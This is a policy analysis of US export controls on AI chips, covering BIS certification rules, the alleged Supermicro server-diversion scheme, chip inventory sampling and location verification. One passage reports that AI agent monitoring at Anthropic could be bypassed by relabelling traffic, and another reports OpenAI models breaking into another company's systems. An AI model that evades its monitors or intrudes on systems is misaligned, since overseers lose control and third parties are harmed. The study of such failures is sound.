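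An exporter now needs a license if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading the work over several networked buildings. The rule also applies if an operator that already owns the chips later starts renting them to Chinese companies on this scale. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the rule.

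Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now also need a license, unless the recipient qualifies as a US-headquartered company. This may do more to create accountability than the remote-access provision, under which an exporter that lacks "knowledge" doesn't have to apply for a license and so certifies nothing. Under a country-wide requirement, somebody must describe the buyer and the use to BIS, whatever the exporter suspects.

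### Asking the data center to certify

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, which took effect on October 2, 2024, lets a data center operator in certain countries apply for advance approval itself. American exporters can then send chips to the approved operator under a general authorization instead of applying for many separate licenses, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain.

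A person who can legally bind the operator must sign a statement with the application, accepting the program's limits on the operator's use of the chips and agreeing to keep records and admit US inspectors. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS may also ask for detailed information about the operator's customers and security, and the host country's government must give assurances that the technology will be safe.

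This makes the signer much better placed to know the facts, since an operator knows who rents its machines and an American exporter usually does not. But the signer is likely to be abroad, where American prosecutors would have trouble reaching them. Revoking the operator's approval is probably a more practical sanction, since the operator would lose its easy supply of chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have built a worldwide licensing system partly on such approvals. "Universal" validated end users, from the United States and some allied and partner countries, could have built data centers almost anywhere on a single authorization, while "national" ones could have built them in specified places. A separate exception would have allowed exports of small quantities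 of chips to most countries if the buyer certified that it was within an annual limit equal to about 1,700 Nvidia H100s.

BIS announced in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. This left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. More than a year later, BIS was still answering questions about whether companies headquartered in China needed a license for their offices in other countries. They did, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

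| Arrangement | Who signs or submits | What about | How the government can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BIS license | Any user the applicant has added to its account | The parties, the goods and their use, with a duty to report changes | Review by BIS and other agencies; requests for more documents |
| China and Macau certifications (January 2026) | The same, plus an independent lab | US supply, the recipient's security and remote users; the lab covers chip performance only | Lab tests on samples; any method BIS considers appropriate |
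| Data center validated end user (2024) | Someone who can legally bind the operator | Following the program's rules on use, records and inspections | Review before approval; host-government assurances; site visits |
| Small-quantity exception in the Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | The buyer | Staying within the annual limit | Comparing different suppliers' sales to the same buyer |
| Remote-access control (November 2026) | The license applicant, but only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the use | The data center and its Chinese customers | Review of the application, or an investigation if there was none |

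None of these arrangements requires an exporter's signer to meet section 120.67's standards for knowledge, authority or a protected right to refuse. The validated end-user statement comes closest, because its signer must at least have the power to commit the operator.

### Warning signs and "reason to know"

Much therefore depends on the EAR's definition of knowledge, which includes "reason to know" and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The government can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning more. This is close to the conscious avoidance that prosecutors could allege against Brandt, who read about the builder's Middle Eastern order and did not ask about it. In a civil case, though, BIS does not have to prove knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt.

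Under BIS's standing guidance, an exporter may generally rely on what a customer tells it without checking, unless something looks wrong or the rules specifically require a check. If there is a warning sign, the exporter has to look into it. If it cannot resolve the concern, BIS advises it to hold off on the transaction or submit the facts to the agency.

In May 2025, BIS published a list of warning signs specific to AI chips. They include a buyer that had never bought advanced chips before the first controls in October 2022, a buyer that will not say who will use the chips, and a data center operator that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run them. BIS also advised companies to check when a new customer was founded and who owns it. The guidance created no new offenses, but it made it much harder for a seller to argue later that it had not understood what these facts might mean.

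Power supply is the easiest of these to check with arithmetic. Suppose a company founded in 2024 orders 500 servers for a site in Malaysia. Each server holds eight H200s and draws about 10 kilowatts, so the order needs about 5 megawatts before cooling. The site has 1 megawatt, enough for about 100 servers. Either the other 400 are going somewhere else, or the buyer has plans it hasn't mentioned.

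If the seller asks, the buyer may produce a lease on a second building with plenty of power. The seller can check that the building exists, and the sale may be proper. If the seller knows the site's capacity and ships all 500 without asking, an investigator can argue that the seller was aware of a high probability of diversion. That argument would be much stronger if an engineer had written in an email, "they can't possibly run these."

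The weakness of this standard is that it depends on which facts reach the company and whether anyone there puts them together. A salesperson may know when the buyer was founded, while only an engineer knows how much power the site has. An empowered official would have the authority to ask both, but the EAR do not require a company to appoint one.

### How far Nvidia can see

Nvidia designs chips, other companies make them, and Nvidia sells many of them to server makers. A server maker may sell the finished servers to a distributor, which may sell them to a data center that rents them to users. Nvidia can screen the companies it deals with directly. It knows mostly what its customers choose to tell it about later buyers, plus what it learns through technical support and repairs.

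Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, blamed a "very complicated" supply chain for chip smuggling when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had not previously acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

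Senators from both parties were dissatisfied with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", and said the committee would find out who knew what and when. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors to justify sales to China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces both statements. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, questioned Huang's credibility and wanted the committee to subpoena Nvidia's board, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

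Huang's explanation is convincing for servers that have changed hands three times, but less so for a large customer that Nvidia knows well. Much of the questioning concerned Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Even when the supply chain is very complicated further down, Nvidia can still find out who its own big customers are and whether they have the buildings to house what they order.

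Nvidia's defense is that it did not know about the diversion, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what the government had told it. If Commerce had warned Nvidia about a particular customer and Nvidia kept selling without resolving the warning, it could hardly claim it had no reason to know. Nvidia's position would be much stronger if the letters were vague or the government had looked at the same customer and found nothing. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

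Some of the conduct that angers the senators may have been legal. Scott complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Under BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, data centers in those countries could generally sell them that access. The November rule includes statements about whether some of those arrangements were lawful all along. Morrison Foerster considers these statements significant but open to challenge. Smuggling the servers into China was illegal throughout.

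The dispute would be easier to settle if these sales had required an export license. An application would have named the buyer and the intended use, and investigators could now compare it with what Nvidia had been told. A sale to a genuinely Singaporean company needed no license before November 2026, so Congress is using letters and the memory of Nvidia's chief executive to try to reconstruct what the company knew.

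## The Supermicro case: compliance holds on AI server shipments

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors have described these sales in far more detail than the Senate has obtained about Nvidia's. The servers came from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds them around Nvidia's chips. Supermicro had a compliance team that could hold shipments. Prosecutors say the team did so and that the servers reached China anyway.

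No trial has tested this account. One of the three has pleaded guilty, another denies the charges, and the third has not appeared in court.

### The buyer in Southeast Asia

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and ran business development as a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers from Supermicro as if Company-1 would use them itself.

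Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 from there. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers held Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Neither Supermicro nor the defendants had a license to send the servers to China.

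Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Some news reports, such as Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, treat that whole amount as diverted. The Justice Department's announcement, however, gives a diversion figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China.

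Company-1 had grown very quickly. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reports that it brought in about $99.7 million in the last quarter of Supermicro's 2024 fiscal year, or a little under $8 million a week, making it the eleventh most profitable customer. In the spring of 2025, the diverted servers alone came to roughly $170 million a week for three weeks, about 22 times as much. Demand for AI servers was high enough that a real customer might have grown this fast, but it would have needed buildings to house the servers.

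### How the holds came off

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team responded by placing holds on shipments and starting audits, according to Nonproarchive. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang then took steps to get the holds removed and undermine the audits.

When questions came up about Company-1's purchases, the defendants allegedly exchanged drafts of false answers on encrypted messaging apps. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

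Prosecutors also allege, in a passage of the indictment quoted by CRN, that the defendants "pressured" some members of the compliance team to authorize shipments. That could mean anything from repeated phone calls to a threat of dismissal. It suggests that the compliance team had the power to release shipments, because otherwise there would have been little point in pressuring them. Supermicro's procedure seems to have matched the BIS guidelines fairly well, except when an employee had to say no to a founder of the company.

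Liaw was particularly difficult to refuse because his job was to bring in business and he was also a director. An employee who escalated a dispute over a compliance hold as far as the board would have been appealing to a body that included him.

The leases were easier to challenge. If each server held eight chips, cost $350,000 and drew 10 kilowatts, Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought about 7,100 servers, which would need 71 megawatts before cooling. The price is an assumption, but it gives the right scale. A compliance employee could have called the landlord or asked for several months of electricity bills. A conspirator could forge those bills too, but would then have to keep the lease, the landlord's story and the utility's records consistent with one another.

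Supermicro's audits had a different weakness, the auditor. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Scannell reports an allegation that one compliance auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 instead of conducting the audit. Sun supplied the auditor with photos and videos of servers in the warehouse. Someone at headquarters reading the audit report could not easily have told whether the auditor had counted the servers or only looked at pictures of them.

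### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the servers in the pictures were "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines. It says the defendants staged thousands of them where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases, including some in a rented warehouse for an audit that Supermicro carried out in August 2025. According to the department, the real servers had already gone to China.

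Some of the same replicas reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection. Nonproarchive dates the inspection to December 2025 and calls it a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial number stickers, and packed everything into Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

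Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, but they do not say in their announcement whether it succeeded. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has said the scheme deceived federal authorities and the company's compliance team.

The trick depends on inspectors relying on stickers. Replica servers cannot start up, so an inspector could have exposed it in an afternoon by plugging in 20 randomly chosen machines and reading the serial numbers stored in their chips. If the warehouse lacked the power to run even a few servers, that would also have been useful to know.

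Leaving the servers in boxes was a warning sign. AI servers are expensive and lose value quickly as new chips come out, so a genuine data center operator wants them running as soon as possible. Company-1 was apparently content to keep thousands of them in storage. An auditor sent to confirm that the servers were in the warehouse could have done so without asking why they were being stored.

### What Sun admitted and Liaw denies

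In March 2026 each of the three defendants faced one count of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act and two lesser conspiracy counts, with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*. Sun also pleaded not guilty at first.

Sun changed his plea on October 8. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, in a deal with prosecutors. A judge will sentence him on September 8, 2027. That would give him time to testify against Liaw first, but Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* notes that the details of any cooperation are undisclosed.

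Sun's plea is an admission about his own conduct. Prosecutors say he was the man using the hair dryer in the warehouse, while Liaw and Chang dealt with the holds inside Supermicro. The plea therefore makes the allegations about dummy servers considerably more credible, but it is much weaker evidence of who got the holds lifted or how.

Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and by October he had still not appeared in court. If he is in Taiwan, American prosecutors cannot count on his return, because the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan.

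The court had set a trial for November 2. On December 8 prosecutors widened the case with a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier charges. It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* reports that Shao heads a Chinese electronics company, which prosecutors have not named.

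Prosecutors say some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its customers. Senators had questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about Megaspeed five days earlier. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as working on Megaspeed's behalf, but the company is not one of the three defendants. Megaspeed is in the same region as Company-1, but that does not show that they are the same company.

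Charging someone of Liaw's rank is unusual. According to Mondaq, criminal enforcement involving BIS has traditionally ended in corporate settlements and outside monitors, not executive arrests. Still, the charges are consistent with earlier export cases, in which the government mostly pursued people it accused of deceiving others. Prosecutors have not charged any member of Supermicro's compliance team.

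### How Supermicro responded

*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) stressed from the start that the company was not a defendant. Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day, and the share price fell by about 30%. In a letter to stakeholders, Supermicro (2026) called itself a victim and said it no longer had any relationship with the employees and other parties it had identified. According to Constantin, it added in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, a statement that does not cover Liaw.

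Supermicro may still owe a civil penalty. The maximum is twice the transaction value, which for $510 million of servers would be more than $1 billion. In the Amplifier Research case, BIS treated the company as knowing what its dishonest export manager knew. BIS would find it easier to do the same with a director and senior vice president, especially as the sales added to Supermicro's revenue. Supermicro's best argument is that its compliance team tried to stop the shipments and that its executives lied to the team.

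BIS once charged Supermicro with selling goods while knowing that export violations would occur, and with wrongly declaring that it did not need a license, according to Fortune (2026). The company settled in September 2006 in a case over exports to Iran, and the government called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes" in its sentencing memo. Supermicro had already set up an in-house export control program by the time it settled, so the program was about 20 years old when prosecutors charged Liaw.

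DeAnna Luna became acting chief compliance officer the day after prosecutors unsealed the indictment. She had been Supermicro's vice president for global trade and sanctions compliance since 2024 and had previously worked at Intel and Teledyne, according to National Law Review. The company also advertised several trade compliance jobs. Luna presumably knows better than any outsider how the compliance team handled Company-1, but her position on that team is also why someone else should judge how well it did.

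On April 7, Supermicro's independent directors began an investigation into the alleged scheme and the trade compliance program. Fortune (2026) reports that Scott Angel, the newest director, leads it with Tally Liu, who chairs the audit committee. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in the consultants AlixPartners, and both firms report directly to the two directors. This keeps the investigation independent of Supermicro's managers. If the compliance team could have reported to the same two posts in 2025, it might have been able to bypass Liaw.

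### The California and Taiwan cases

In early October 2026, federal prosecutors charged the owner of a California company with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. An empowered official would be less useful in a company like that. If the owner is the smuggler, the only person who can protect the official is the one who wants the goods shipped, and there may be no independent directors to complain to. The charges are unproven, but they suggest that a small company can handle a large quantity of AI hardware.

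In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, reportedly including an Nvidia manager, in another chip-smuggling case. The EAR apply to American chips anywhere in the world, but a Taiwanese court cannot convict anyone under the Export Control Reform Act, so the prosecutors needed offenses under Taiwan's own law. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act provides prison terms for unlicensed exports of strategic goods to restricted destinations. As of 2025, however, China was a restricted destination mainly for certain chipmaking equipment.

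A prosecutor who cannot use export law may still be able to charge someone with forging a document or making a false entry in a company's records. Even a country that does not restrict AI servers may therefore punish someone for lying in writing about where the servers are going. This gives a signed end-use statement some value abroad beyond supporting an American license application.

### Which ITAR powers would have helped

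An empowered official at Supermicro would probably have had no application to refuse, because sales to Southeast Asia often needed no license at the time. The November 2026 rule now requires a license for sales to five countries. If Company-1 was in one of them, Supermicro would have to describe the company to BIS, and BIS would see the company's orders growing. Liaw also could not have cancelled an official's refusal to sign the way he allegedly got holds removed.

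A legal power to stop shipments would have added little, since the compliance team already had that power in practice. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that the scheme was sophisticated and that the compliance team had apparently not detected it. That seems slightly unfair if the team placed holds and ordered audits. It evidently suspected something, but either could not prove it or could not enforce its decision.

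These two failures call for different remedies. If the employees released the servers because they believed the leases and the audits, protecting their jobs would not have changed their decision. In that case, they needed an auditor chosen by neither Chang nor Company-1, unannounced visits, and a rule requiring someone to switch on a sample of the machines. The ITAR let an empowered official "inquire into any aspect" of a deal, but asking Company-1 more questions would mostly have produced more false answers.

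If the compliance team released the servers because Liaw pressured them, job protection matters much more. The ITAR's ban on "adverse recourse" would help only if it also covered holds and gave employees a remedy they could use against a founder. Prosecutors allege both deception and pressure, while Supermicro's letter mentions only deception. The compliance team's emails could settle much of this at trial, for instance by showing whether anyone doubted the leases before approving a shipment.

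Making the compliance staff more personally liable would be a poor remedy in either case. A larger penalty might have made someone check the leases more carefully, but it would not have reduced Liaw's power. If the allegations are true, Liaw himself was already risking decades in prison.

The most promising power comes from the RTX settlement, not the ordinary ITAR rules. RTX's special compliance officer must tell DDTC about any difficulty in doing the job. If someone at Supermicro had owed BIS the same duty, an executive's attempt to get a hold lifted would itself have been a reason to contact BIS. BIS might then have inspected Company-1's warehouse before the largest known shipments left in spring 2025, instead of that December, though it would still have had to plug in the servers to check them.

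## Adapting the role to AI chips and compute

An officer at Supermicro could have vouched for the sale to Company-1, but not for where the servers were six months later or what anyone was computing on them. A government that wants to hold a named person accountable for AI chips must therefore decide what that person certifies. That person could certify that a sale of chips is lawful, that installed chips are still where their owner declared them to be, or that an operator kept its use of computing power within a limit.

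The ITAR empowered official role fits sales best. A license application requires a single decision at one moment, and the official can get most of the facts by reading documents and asking questions. If the official refuses to sign, goods that need a license stay in the country. The role fits less well when the official must certify where chips are and how they are used, because both can change from day to day. Chips that are in place when the official signs can be moved the next morning, and refusing to sign later does not bring them back.

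| What the officer certifies | Period the statement covers | Who knows the facts | Direct effect of refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale is lawful | The time of the application | Sales staff, engineers, the buyer | Goods that need a license cannot lawfully leave |
| The chips are where the owner declared | Every day since the last statement | Data center and shipping staff | None, since missing chips have already gone |
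| Computing stayed within a limit | The whole period | AI researchers, staff who manage the machines | None, since the computing is finished |

A rule could attach a consequence to refusals. For example, if an operator failed to send its quarterly statement, its suppliers might have to stop shipping to it until the regulator had inspected the site. Under the January 2026 rule on exports to China and Macau, by contrast, the exporter certifies before the chips leave, although recipients must in effect adopt a compliance framework, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

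### Counting 20,000 chips

Suppose a data center in Malaysia has 20,000 H200s, eight to a server, and an officer there must certify every quarter that all of them are on site. Checking every chip would be slow, so the officer checks a random sample.

If 2% of the chips are missing, 400 are gone and 19,600 remain. A chip picked at random from the inventory then has a 98% chance of being there. The chance that *n* random picks all turn out to be there is about 0.98 to the power *n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, that figure must be no more than 5%:

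0.98^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) = 148.3

The officer therefore needs to check 149 chips. This is slightly too many, because the calculation allows the same chip to be picked twice. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact formula for sampling without repeats, which lowers the number to 148. The size of the data center hardly matters. If 2% of 200,000 chips were missing, 149 checks would still be enough.

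Sampling works much less well against small thefts. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 20 of the 20,000 chips were missing, the officer would have to check about 2,800. For the same chance of noticing a single missing chip, the officer would have to check 19,000.

The officer also has to spread the checks across many servers. A thief would probably take whole servers, so the officer needs to visit about as many servers as the calculation gives for chips. Checking all eight chips in each of 19 servers makes 152 checks, but 19 randomly chosen servers have only a 32% chance of including a missing one.

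The operator should not know in advance which chips will be inspected. For treaty inspections, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors specify a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers and that the operator then provide access to them. It recommends short notice and random timing, which make cover-ups harder.

A clean sample would be good evidence that fewer than 2% of the 20,000 chips were missing, but it would not prove that all of them were there. In an honest certificate, the officer would state how many chips they checked, how they chose them and what they found. The officer would also have to list legitimate absences. If 5% of the chips failed each year and were sent for repair, about 250 would leave every quarter, which is more than half the number missing in this example.

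### Replicas and chip-level checks

The calculation assumes that whoever checks on a missing chip will notice that it is missing. Dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case can make that assumption false. If the officer only reads stickers and the replicas have the right ones, neither 149 checks nor 20,000 will find a missing chip.

Doing more checks can sometimes make up for their unreliability. If the officer recognized half of the replicas, 299 checks would again give a 95% chance of finding one. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) includes a similar calculation for hidden clusters of 16 chips that together carry out one large training run. Finding at least one cluster within two years would take about 24,000 inspections a year if every visit to the right building succeeded, and about 48,000 if only half did. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency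 makes roughly 30,000 a year.

But these figures hold only if the failures are independent. An inspector fooled by one replica will probably be fooled by every other replica from the same workshop, so a better check, such as switching the machines on, helps more than a larger sample.

A stronger check could use a secret digital key stored inside each chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector compares the signature with the manufacturer's records. A replica does not have the key, but it could pass the number over the internet to the real chip in China and return that chip's signature.

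Timing the answer would expose that trick. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so even at the speed of light, a message from Singapore to Shenzhen and back takes at least 17 milliseconds. A chip in the same city as the inspector's computer could answer in one or two milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Regulators could run this test every day without visiting the building.

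The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip location verification, says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia chips and that Nvidia agrees it can implement the checks in software. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary verify the location and ownership of exported chips. The bill was cleared for a vote of the full House in March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

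Chip-level checks would still leave the officer with work to do. A chip that does not respond may be in China, in a repair shop, or on a network its owner keeps off the internet for security, and someone on site has to find out which. The checks would also fail if a smuggler extracted a chip's key, and they would not identify who is using the chip.

### Certifying how computing power was used

Suppose an agreement bans any training run of more than 10^25 operations. The 20,000 chips in Malaysia, running at 40% of their maximum speed, could reach that limit in about 15 days. The operator could break the limit six times in a quarter without moving any chips, so the officer could count every chip correctly and still not detect the violations.

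Checking use therefore requires records from the whole period. An inspector could compare the operator's list of computing jobs with the electricity the chips consumed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few standard meters might measure a whole data center's power, while precise measurements of individual chips could mean altering thousands of servers. The cheaper measurements leave a larger margin of error, in which someone could hide a prohibited job. An implausible list would also justify an inspection, for example if an AI company claimed to have used $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

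Another approach is to check a sample of chips for evidence of past training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save snapshots of the model they are training at random times, and that an inspector later examine some of the chips. If the Malaysian operator used 4,000 of its 20,000 chips for a prohibited run, the run would take about 73 days. If each chip saved a snapshot every 100 days on average, about 52% of the 4,000 would save at least one during the run. A chip picked at random from all 20,000 would then have about a 10% chance of containing evidence, and the inspector would need to examine 28. The difficult part is preventing anyone from disabling or falsifying the snapshots.

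Labels on computing jobs are no more trustworthy than stickers on servers. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found an example when it examined how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labeled as coming from one program, and changing a single setting relabeled the traffic so that it bypassed the monitors (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). An officer who relied on job labels to certify computing use could make the same kind of mistake.

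A limit can also be designed to be easier to certify. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how many chips a party owns can be checked without information about what the chips do. Inspectors would need only a declaration of ownership and some way to look for hidden chips. However, such a cap also restricts harmless uses.

### The closest proposals

No published proposal appears to recommend an ITAR-style empowered official, by name, for AI chips or computing power. The closest proposals would place an outsider on site.

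In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit and oversee private export auditors for certain classes of goods. Importers would have to hire these auditors, who would look for diversion through on-site inspections and other methods. The proposal is meant to extend enforcement beyond BIS's own limited capacity and to give firms a reason to invent better ways of detecting diversion. Auditors would check where goods are after export, which an empowered official's signature does not establish. But an importer that chooses and pays its auditor will prefer a lenient one, so the plan depends on BIS being willing to withdraw accreditation.

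Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as senior employees. They argue that outside tests cannot show how a company uses and supervises its own models. Several industries already have resident inspectors, they note. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present. The evaluators could also check compliance with future limits on training compute, which would require access to internal records and to the staff who implement the limits.

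The early trials were small. METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks, and one of the flaws that person found was fixed in less than a day. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

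Charnock and colleagues also recommend making a named senior employee formally accountable for the company's response to what the evaluators find. They acknowledge that this person may want to play down bad news or lack the authority to act on it, so they recommend that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board. This employee would have some of an empowered official's personal responsibility, but would be responding to findings made by others.

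Cloud companies are well placed to check who uses chips because they bill the customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and certify their procedures every year. The later AI Diffusion Rule, now defunct, added a warning sign for cloud providers to watch for, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Identity checks can show that a customer is a Singaporean company, but not that the company is renting the machines for itself.

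### Seniority and written powers

California came close to requiring senior executives at AI companies to sign compliance statements. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to make senior staff responsible for compliance. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed a yearly compliance statement for the attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, also required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance.

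Other state requirements apply to the company as a whole. California's SB 53 requires developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use, every quarter by default. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A chip officer's quarterly statement could follow SB 53's quarterly schedule, but neither requirement gives an employee the right to refuse to sign.

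The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is looser still. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

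In December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The published commitments concern models, though one of the companies, Nvidia, mainly sells chips.

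These teams could be a convenient place to put a certifying officer, but the officer's powers would need to match what they certify. To certify a sale, the officer needs the power to hold a shipment, which the ITAR does not expressly provide. To certify location, the officer must be able to enter any room without notice, switch on any machine and stop equipment at the loading dock. To certify use, the officer needs the original job records and the power to suspend a job.

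An empowered official may be a compliance specialist with authority over policy. A specialist is probably senior enough to handle sales, but would struggle to suspend a training run that the chief executive has promised to investors. An officer who certifies how chips are used should therefore rank just below the chief executive and be able to go directly to independent directors. A board member, who holds this role in Germany, would have more power but also more reason to want the run finished.

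### Overruling and dismissing the officer

Someone must be able to overrule the officer, because officers can make expensive mistakes. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping all 20,000 chips costs $960,000 a day. If nobody could overrule that decision, the officer would come under heavy pressure never to stop the chips.

A reasonable arrangement would let independent directors overrule an officer's refusal within a day or two, in writing, with a copy to the regulator. The officer would not have to sign, and the company could not ask a second officer without showing them the first refusal. The regulator could then respond in steps. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors with ambiguous evidence first ask for clarification and then investigate the site or staff involved.

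Protection from dismissal should cover holds and reports as well as refusals to sign, and it should give the officer a remedy of their own. The ITAR does neither, but Congress is considering a bill that would come closer. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a whistleblower program at BIS, and Lawfare describes its main terms as confidentiality, protection against retaliation, and a reward of 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty. The maximum civil penalty for an illegal $100 million shipment is $200 million, so the reward could reach $60 million, though actual penalties may be much lower.

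Supporters argue that BIS cannot enforce its rules well enough alone. In its *Issue Brief*, IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, expects the program to pay for itself out of penalties. The program is modeled on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. Lawfare describes a violation that came to light too late. Millions of chips had gone to China by the time an outside firm had alerted the chipmaker TSMC and TSMC had told the US authorities.

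The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

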